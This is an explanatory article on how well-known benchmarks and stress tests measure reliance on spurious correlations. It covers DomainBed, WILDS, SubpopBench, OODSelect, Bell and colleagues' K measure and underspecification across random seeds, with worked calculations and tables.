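Many standard benchmarks do not contain these failures. On several widely used benchmarks of shifted data, a model that relies on every correlation in its training set also does well on the shifted set, so a good score is weak evidence that the model avoids shortcuts. On other benchmarks, relying on shortcuts does lower the score, but these benchmarks rank training methods so differently that the choice of benchmark can decide which method looks best.

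### DomainBed, WILDS and SubpopBench

Domain generalization means training a model on several data sources, called domains, and using it on a new one. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared methods using DomainBed, a testbed they built with seven datasets, each containing several domains. One dataset, PACS, shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a researcher can train on three styles and test on the fourth. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods under the same conditions, carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on every dataset. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in the earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

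On WILDS, which includes shifts to new hospitals and cameras, models performed much worse on new data than on familiar data, even with methods that excelled on artificial tasks. SubpopBench (Yang et al., 2023) focuses on changes in the proportions of groups. It compares 22 methods on datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA, mainly by worst-group accuracy.

Ordinary training often achieves the best OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks, even though it uses any correlation that lowers the training loss and so should lose the most accuracy when correlations break. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that many of the benchmarks are flawed because the correlations that matter in training still hold, or nearly hold, in the test data.

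Another explanation for the results on DomainBed is a shortage of training domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang argue this in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, where they prove that a method needs a certain number of training domains to reach a small error on a new one. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommends using several test domains and replacing the usual supervised pre-training with self-supervised pre-training, which needs no labels, or with training from scratch.

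Colored MNIST supports Wang and colleagues' side of the argument. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists the accuracy of 14 standard methods, including ordinary training, when the test domain has reversed colours. They scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, although classifying by shape would give 75%. Relying on colour greatly reduced accuracy under this shift, and the other standard methods matched ordinary training only because they failed too. The paper's proposed method reached 59.9%.

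A summary score can hide such a result. The new method raised average accuracy over the three Colored MNIST domains by 12.7 points, from 52.7% to 65.4%. That improvement adds 1.8 points to the average over DomainBed's seven datasets.

### When a shift makes shortcuts costly

Let f_core be the best classifier for the training source that uses only core features, and f_all the best one that uses every feature. On the training source, f_all is at least as accurate as f_core. A shift tests reliance on spurious features only if this order reverses on the new data:

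OOD accuracy of f_core > OOD accuracy of f_all

If the inequality fails, a method that removes the spurious features scores lower than ordinary training, and the benchmark is misspecified. An earlier workshop paper from the same research group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition under which the method scores higher. The correlation between spurious features and labels must change direction in the new data, or the spurious features' signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

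A small calculation shows how far is enough. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and that a core feature and a spurious feature each have mean y and standard deviation 1 in training, with no other link between them. The best classifier adds the two values and takes the sign. In the new data, the spurious feature's mean becomes m × y, so m = 1 means no change, m = 0 means no remaining correlation and m = −1 means a full reversal. In terms of the bell-curve function Φ,

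accuracy of f_all = Φ((1 + m) / √2)

accuracy of f_core = Φ(1) = 84.1%

| m | Accuracy of f_all | Accuracy of f_core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −0.5 | 63.8% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Using the spurious feature improves accuracy as long as m is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At m = 0.7, removing it would lower accuracy by another 4.4 points, even though the weaker correlation has already lowered f_all's accuracy by 3.6 points and made the benchmark appear to contain a harmful shift. Extra noise can also make f_core more accurate than f_all, which happens at m = 1 once the spurious feature's standard deviation exceeds √3, or about 1.73.

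Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, obtained the same pattern in a simulation with a numerical target:

y = a x + s (b · r) + noise

Here x is a feature that causes y, r is a list of non-causal features, and s was 1 in training. A linear regression on all the features did better than one on x alone when s was also 1 in the test, but worse when s was −1.

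Machlanski and colleagues used the simulation to reinterpret a 2024 study by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, in which models that used all features consistently outperformed models restricted to causal ones. They examined the three datasets where the gap was largest, on income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the non-causal features had almost the same relation to the label in the training and deployment data, so dropping them discarded reliable information. The relation changed a lot for several features classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income data, perhaps because the datasets omit other causes. The 2024 study therefore doesn't show that relying on non-causal features is safe under a shift that changes their relation to the label.

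### What a rising line can establish

If relying on a spurious feature hurts accuracy after a shift, a model that relies on it more gains in-distribution accuracy and loses out-of-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation across models. They therefore treat such a correlation, known as accuracy on the line, as a warning that a benchmark can't test for shortcuts.

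This warning depends on which models are in the plot. In the calculation above with m = 0.2, f_core scores 84.1% and f_all scores 80.2%, so the shift passes the test. Now suppose every model in a study weights the two features equally, and the models differ only in the variance v of the random error in their scores. On the probit scale, their ID accuracy is 2/√(2 + v) and their OOD accuracy is 1.2/√(2 + v). The second is always 0.6 times the first, so the models form a perfect rising line even though ignoring the spurious feature would help. A rising line is strong evidence against a benchmark only if some of the models rely on the spurious feature much less than others. An ordinary collection of models may not vary enough in this respect, as Teney and colleagues found on Camelyon17.

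### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. According to Stanford HAI, many of the image datasets showed accuracy on the line, so the researchers classed them as misspecified. They also examined CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task in WILDS, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too. They advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results over datasets, and select models using tests that reflect the intended use.

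Datasets with a strong, simple spurious feature most clearly contain the failures they are meant to detect. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) puts Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds in this category and argues that they favour methods that use group labels, while the subtler shifts typical of DomainBed weaken the conditions those methods need. Researchers score Waterbirds and CelebA by worst-group accuracy, so a model that relies on the spurious feature can't make up for errors on a rare group with its accuracy on the majority.

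Whether a model passes depends on the training domains as well as the test domain. In Colored MNIST, relying on colour lowers accuracy only in the domain with reversed colours. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results with a fourth domain added. When colour in that domain agreed with the label in the usual direction, but less strongly, the worst domain's accuracy remained far below the median. It came much closer to the median when the added domain was a second reversed one, because the training data now contained the reversal too.

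The amount of training data can also affect how well a benchmark separates methods. In a Colored MNIST experiment, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* compared ordinary training with a reference network that can't use colour because it was trained on grey images. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69.0% OOD accuracy and the reference 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%. A dataset that is a useful test at one training-set size may hardly separate methods at another, so knowing which dataset was used isn't enough to judge the test.

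### A rising total can hide a falling part

Benchmarks usually give one accuracy for the whole OOD set. Suppose that three models have these accuracies, and that the OOD set consists of two halves of equal size:

| Model | ID accuracy | First half of OOD data | Second half of OOD data | All OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 85% | 70% | 47% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 44% | 62.0% |

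Total OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, so the plot shows accuracy on the line. Anyone who chooses the model with the highest ID accuracy will choose model 3, which is the worst of the three on half of the new data.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a procedure called OODSelect to look for such halves when nobody has labelled the groups. It works as follows:

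1. Train many different models on the ID data and measure each one's held-out accuracy. The study used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, from older image networks to transformers.
2. Test every model on every OOD example and record the results in a table, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Give each OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the example belongs to the subset. Each model's accuracy on the subset is then a weighted average of its row in the table.
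4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and subset accuracy as low as possible, with both on the probit scale.
5. Repeat the search for subsets of different sizes, and keep the largest one with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

The quantity that step 4 minimises is

corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ (S − Σ sⱼ)²

Here sⱼ is the weight of example j, S is the intended size of the subset, and λ sets the penalty for missing that size. In the table of three models, the search would begin with the second half, where the correlation is −1.

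Models trained on four collections of chest X-rays had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. The OOD data came from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over all the OOD images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). Another analysis in the same paper gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14. The correlation was −0.83 at 50,000 images and −0.02 at 60,000. It is therefore well supported that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises on a subset of 70% of the images, but 77% is close to the largest subset that shows this pattern.

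The next table applies that second analysis to all the datasets. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| Test data | Correlation on all OOD data | Share in the selected subset | Correlation in the subset | Rank correlation in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
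| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The PACS subset is little evidence of a hidden failure, because it has only 250 images and its two correlations have opposite signs. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that a subset this small may not be informative. The hospital 5 subset is larger, but its two correlations also have opposite signs. In a smaller subset of 15,000 images, a tenth of that hospital's data, both correlations are clearly negative (−0.58 and −0.71), so the evidence there supports a hidden failure.

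The size of a subset also overstates how many examples better models get wrong more often. In the table of three models, accuracy rises by 10 points per model on the first half and falls by 3 on the second. Accuracy still falls if the subset combines the entire second half with slightly less than 30% of the first, which makes up nearly 65% of the data in total. The search can also add examples that every model gets right, since they don't change the order of the models.

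### Do the selected subsets reveal shortcuts?

A search over 71,433 X-rays could find a falling pattern by coincidence, so Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models into three sets. They used 60% to choose the examples, 20% to select the best version of the search and the last 20% to calculate the final correlations. The pattern persisted in models not used for selection, though it was weaker when they came from different families of network than the models used for selection.

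They also compared the selected examples with other subsets of the same size. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, about the same as the full set. The hardest examples, those that the most models got wrong, usually had correlations near zero. In the X-rays, the hardest 7,500 reached −0.44, but the selected 7,500 reached −0.98. Subsets of the images least like the training data often had positive correlations. This similarity was measured with CLIP, a network that represents images and text as lists of numbers. The selected subsets are therefore not simply the most difficult or unfamiliar images.

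These controls show that many models share the pattern, but they don't identify its cause. Wrong labels in the OOD data could also explain it. A more accurate model is less likely to predict the wrong label, so it scores lower on mislabelled images. The comparison with the hardest examples doesn't fully rule this out, because an image that only the better models get "wrong" won't be among the hardest.

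Another result is some evidence that wrong labels don't explain the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which link images with text, without training them on the task. The models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected X-rays had a correlation of 0.94. If wrong labels were the cause, vision-language models with higher ID accuracy should also have done worse on those X-rays. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that the models are robust, because for them both sets of images are outside the task's training data, or both may have been in their pre-training data.

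The X-rays come with medical records, so the subset can be compared more directly with the full set. The share of images with no abnormality was almost the same in both (39% in the subset and 38% in the full set), so a change in that share can't explain the result. But 68% of the subset had the label for "other" conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. The two also differed in patients' sex and race, and in the share with support devices, a category that includes tubes. These differences are consistent with a shortcut like the chest drain, but the study doesn't isolate one.

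The selected camera-trap pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out resembled the training data, with centred bobcats in daylight. The researchers tried to generate such descriptions with language models, but the results were inconsistent. One generated phrase for the PACS sketches was "extreme weather conditions". A developer can use OODSelect to find examples worth inspecting, but it needs labelled OOD data and hundreds of trained models, and someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

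### Three tests of a benchmark

A benchmark can penalize shortcuts and still be a poor guide to which method works on another problem. When Bell and colleagues compared published SubpopBench scores, results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs in contexts such as grass, rock and water, were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The spread of scores across methods was similar on both benchmarks, so the disagreement didn't arise because every method scored near the top on one of them.

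Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a spurious-correlation benchmark:

- Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy over groups.
- Different methods should get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over methods.
- Benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty should give similar results, and agreement should fall as the difficulties diverge.

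The third test requires a measure of the difficulty that a spurious correlation causes. Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once with ordinary training (M_ERM) and once with extra weight on examples from small groups (M_RW). They then compare how well the two networks predict the labels of the worst test group:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

Here X and Y are the inputs and labels of that group. If the reweighted network gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary network gives it 0.3, the image contributes log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. A high K means reducing the influence of the correlation helps the worst group a lot. A K near zero means the correlation isn't the main problem, and a negative K means reweighting made predictions worse.

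Mutual information can't make this distinction. When Bell and colleagues added increasing noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, making them less useful to a network, K fell but mutual information stayed the same. Adding noise to the birds gave the network more reason to use the background, and K rose while mutual information again stayed the same. K gave similar results when they replaced reweighting with Group DRO or changed the learning rate and batch size. Its main weakness is that it needs accurate group labels. Randomly changing some of them made K less able to detect the correlation.

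They added two benchmarks of their own as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32. In the other, a network has to tell animals from plants in photographs from Asia and Europe. The continent is hard to recognise from the photograph, so the network can't easily use it, and K was only 0.22.

| Benchmark | K | Spread over groups, ordinary training | Spread over methods | Fall in agreement as K diverges |
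|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

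ImageNetBG, a set of photographs meant to test reliance on backgrounds, failed all three tests. MultiNLI and the animals-and-plants set failed the third. The evidence against MultiNLI is weaker than it looks in the table, because K depends on the network. Bell and colleagues say that values from an image network and a language model are not comparable, and only two of the benchmarks they tested consist of text. They also give no cut-off for a low K, so their decision to keep MetaShift but not the animals-and-plants set is partly a matter of judgement.

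### Choosing the benchmark most like the problem

Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. To test the advice, they treated each of seven benchmarks in turn as a new problem, and added Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from different world regions. They compared the advice with two simpler rules, which choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks (Group DRO) or over the valid ones only (ReSample, which evens out group sizes in training). These are the resulting worst-group accuracies:

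| New problem | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
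| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |

The closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight problems, but one of those was a tie, and it led the next-best rule by 0.1 to 1.1 points on the other four. On MetaShift it was 7.7 points worse than the average over valid benchmarks. Even the closest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, had a K of 0.80, compared with 0.18 for MetaShift. The averages over the eight problems were 71.5% for all benchmarks, 72.3% for valid benchmarks and 71.8% for the closest one.

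The more reliable part of the advice is to leave out invalid benchmarks before averaging, which helped on six of nine problems. Choosing by K may help when two benchmarks really are similar, as Citybirds and Waterbirds are, but the researchers built Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds. The best method can change even on a single benchmark. DFR led on Waterbirds in the published scores, but LISA, which trains on blends of examples, led when Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves.

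The test also assumes that spurious correlations are the main reason a model fails on the new problem. Dollar Street has a low K, and Bell and colleagues suggest that other factors contribute to the errors there. All three rules gave a worst-group accuracy of about 59% on Dollar Street, so a developer with similar data would gain little from choosing carefully among these methods.

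## What do stress tests reveal that held-out accuracy cannot?

Stress tests can reveal differences between models that score the same on held-out data. A stress test checks one requirement of deployment, such as stable output when the background changes. The benchmarks discussed so far mostly compare training methods, but a developer deploys a particular model. Running the same method twice on the same data can produce one model that relies on a shortcut and another that hardly does.

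### One procedure, many models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out accuracy. This is a problem when those models behave differently in deployment. The 2022 version defines the procedure as everything done to train and validate a model, so a developer can reduce underspecification by adding checks or changing the training.

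Underspecification differs from a spurious correlation that improves held-out accuracy. In Colored MNIST, classifying by colour gives higher held-out accuracy than classifying by shape, so a well-trained network will use colour whatever its initialization. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they judge cancerous. Retraining it on the same data wouldn't help, because the ink marks improve accuracy on that data.

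In an underspecified problem, a robust model and a fragile one fit the training source equally well. Which one a run produces depends on details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The dataset is the same in every run, so its statistics can't be used to determine which kind of model a run produced. At most, they can show that both kinds could fit equally well, as in the Dominoes images, where either picture was enough to predict the label.

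The simplest example needs no neural network. A standard epidemic model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered, and the number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine that difference but not β and D separately. These three illustrative pairs all give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The last column is calculated from the model's formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD.

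| D | β | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.70 | 4.5% |
| 5 days | 0.40 | 15.3% |
| 20 days | 0.25 | 47.8% |

D'Amour and colleagues simulated outbreaks from this model and then fitted β and D to the early infections, so the fitted model had the correct form. The forecast still depended on the starting value of D used in the fit, and two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence. Studies of the virus in patients help determine D, and data on contacts between people help determine β.

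Linear models used in genetics have the same weakness. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that used different variants from the clusters. The models' errors were similar on British participants but varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135.

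### Repeating the training with new seeds

For larger models, the researchers kept the data, network and settings fixed and changed only the random seed, apart from a few variations such as the type of network unit in one experiment. They confirmed that the models scored nearly the same on held-out data, then ran the same stress tests on each. If every model's performance drops by about the same amount, a common cause such as harder images can explain the drop. If the drops vary widely, the training procedure did not determine the behaviour being tested.

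The experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on 300 million images. One stress test was ImageNet-C, which artificially damages the ImageNet test photographs, here at the highest strength. The other was ObjectNet, which contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy, with standard deviation over runs in brackets.

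| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Across 50 runs of ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy was more than 20 times larger on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. If the runs follow a bell curve, the best and worst would be about 11 points apart on the pixelated photographs. Held-out accuracy was little help in identifying the better runs, because its correlation with accuracy on each kind of damaged photograph was weak and could have been zero.

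The seed mattered much less on ObjectNet, the only natural shift in the table. A spread of 0.2 points would hardly affect a developer's choice, and for BiT, held-out accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.47 with ObjectNet accuracy. Individual predictions varied more than overall accuracy. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images from the same classes, though models can disagree more when they make more errors. These results are compatible with accuracy on the line, which can't distinguish between models with nearly equal accuracy.

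Two medical experiments each used ten models that differed only in their random starting weights at the fine-tuning stage. The models in the first experiment detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their AUC varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera had 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in spread remained after a correction for sample size (one-sided p = 0.007). Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match the true rates of disease. Two of the models were about equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one.

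The evidence from the second set, which classified skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy varied more between runs within some skin types than overall. When the researchers shuffled the skin types at random, they found that chance could easily explain the spread in three of the four types they examined. The exception was type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin tone, with 798 images and p = 0.03. With four independent comparisons, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

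D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. Across the 100 models, the correlation between these gaps and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The strength of this correlation had little relation to a model's held-out score (rank correlation 0.21), so a model can do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

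### The hundred BERTs

An earlier experiment found an even wider spread. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Every run had a held-out accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on HANS, a test set in which rules of thumb give wrong answers. One such rule is that a sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. BERT made this mistake with the lawyer and the judge. The table covers pairs where that rule fails, and guessing would score 50%.

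| Sentence pair | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A phrase such as "behind the manager" separates subject and verb | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A passive sentence becomes active, with the roles reversed | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The first two rows show underspecification, because some seeds produced a model that always failed and others produced one that was right more often than not. The last row doesn't, because all 100 runs failed on passives. The cause must be something they shared, such as BERT's pre-training or the fine-tuning data. A developer who tested a single run couldn't tell these two situations apart, and might waste time retraining a model that would fail on passives every time.

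*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among these 100 models, the runs that handled word order relatively well and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A little more fine-tuning may therefore not make a fragile run robust. The percentages are out of date, but the experiment is still a good template for testing a training procedure.

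### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test. A subgroup test splits ordinary test data by some attribute and compares the scores, as in the skin experiment and in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It needs labels for the attribute but no new images. If the group is large enough, a low score shows that the model is less accurate for that group on similar data. It doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut, because the group's cases may be harder for any model.

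A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training source, such as retinal photographs from a new camera. A failure shows that the model loses accuracy under the new conditions, but several conditions usually change at once, so the test can't isolate the cause. CounterAnimal, for example, is a set of natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the accuracy gap between the two groups remained after the researchers cropped each picture and replaced its background with grey, so the background can't explain the whole gap.

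A paired test, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation, compares a model's answers to inputs that differ in one respect. They tested models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records by shifting each patient's recorded times by a fixed amount. The time of a blood test partly reflects hospital routine, so a model that relies on it may fail at a hospital with a different routine. Shifting the times and removing blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis changed the predictions of two models that differed only in their random seed, and changed one model's predictions far more than the other's.

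If a model's answer changes within a pair, the change to the input caused it. The test doesn't measure how often such a change will occur in deployment. It also requires that the right answer stay the same within a pair, which is only approximately true here because kidney function varies somewhat over the day. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time information performed just as well on held-out data, so removing the dependence on time need not reduce accuracy.

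### Building a paired test for backgrounds

A developer of a waterbird classifier could test its reliance on backgrounds like this:

1. Cut out about 1,000 birds from photographs that the model has not trained on.
2. Paste each bird onto a water background and a land background, at the same size and position.
3. Make a control pair for each bird from two backgrounds of the same kind, such as two lakes.
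4. Train the model with at least ten seeds, keep everything else fixed, and record each run's held-out accuracy.
5. Calculate each run's flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which its answer changes, for the test pairs and the control pairs separately.
6. Compare the standard deviation of the flip rates over seeds with that of held-out accuracy.

A stress test that changes the background of a picture has to compare two pasted versions, because cutting and pasting lowers accuracy by itself. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on pictures from nine broad classes. The model classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.3% when the object was pasted onto a background from another picture of the same class, and to 76.3% when the background came from a random class. The drop due to misleading backgrounds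 is therefore 6.0 points, the difference between the two pasted sets, rather than the 19.9 points between the originals and the random-class set.

The choice of backgrounds also matters. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each pairing by how dissimilar the object was to the background's original class. All 35 models lost accuracy as dissimilarity grew, scoring about 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar pairings than on the most similar. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around it. But accuracy rose with dissimilarity on a minority of backgrounds, which were more often scenes with human surroundings. A test with only two or three backgrounds could therefore give a misleading result.

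Here are invented results for five seeds, with 10,000 held-out images and 1,000 pairs of each kind:

| Run | Held-out accuracy | Flip rate, water against land | Flip rate, control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 9% | 3% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 24% | 4% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 12% | 3% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 31% | 4% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 14% | 3% |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 points | 9.2 points | 0.5 points |

Some spread would appear even if all the runs were equally good, because each makes slightly different mistakes. If the mistakes on different images are independent, this adds at most √(p(1 − p)/n) to the standard deviation, where p is the accuracy or flip rate and n is the number of images or pairs. For the test pairs, with an average flip rate of 18%, the limit is 1.2 points, so most of the 9.2-point spread must come from real differences between runs. For held-out accuracy, the observed spread is below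 the 0.2-point limit, so choosing run 5 for its held-out accuracy would be close to choosing at random. Run 1 depends less on the background than run 5 does.

The flip rate needs to appear beside accuracy on the pasted pictures, because a model that answers "landbird" every time never flips. The flip rate also counts changes in both directions. If moving from a matching to a mismatched background turns 20% of the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the flip rate is 24% but accuracy falls by 16 points.

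Five runs are too few to reliably find a rare problem. If one run in ten is fragile, five seeds will include no fragile run 59% of the time, ten seeds 35% and thirty seeds 4%. Seed variation also makes it harder to compare two training methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues from simulations that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

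A developer who wants to keep the most stable run should choose it with one half of the pairs and report its flip rate on the other half. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found seeds that scored above 95% when the average was 94.42%, and used this kind of split to check whether they were better or just lucky. Whether a run's advantage carries over to a second test set can depend on the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared runs by the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change can alter the model's answer. For handwritten digits, runs that did well on one test set also did well on a second. For a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation between runs' scores on the two sets was as low as 31.1%.

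### Does passing a test help on natural shifts?

A paired background test can't detect a problem with image tint or a new camera, so somebody has to think to test those too. Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass others. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models, accuracy on HANS had a correlation of about 0.2 or less with accuracy on every other language stress test, including those for spelling errors and negation. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend designing tests around each application's requirements instead of adopting a standard set. In a later article, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) add that developers will usually have to revise their tests, because both the requirements and the world change.

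Even a test of the right property may use an unrealistic version of it. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared accuracy on artificially altered photographs with accuracy on photographs taken in real snow, rain, fog and darkness. Over all conditions, the correlation across models was 0.759, but it varied widely between conditions:

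| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted accuracy in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but this would be of little use to a developer whose cars will drive at night. Better models also tend to score higher across tests, so part of the 0.759 correlation may reflect general quality, which held-out accuracy already measures.

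Generated images can imitate a real deployment change more closely than simple image alterations can. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to redraw a patient's chest X-ray as if another scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. They tested 18 pneumonia classifiers on these images and on real X-rays from the other scanner. The changes in performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration, a change in sharpness. The direction of the change also matched in every case.

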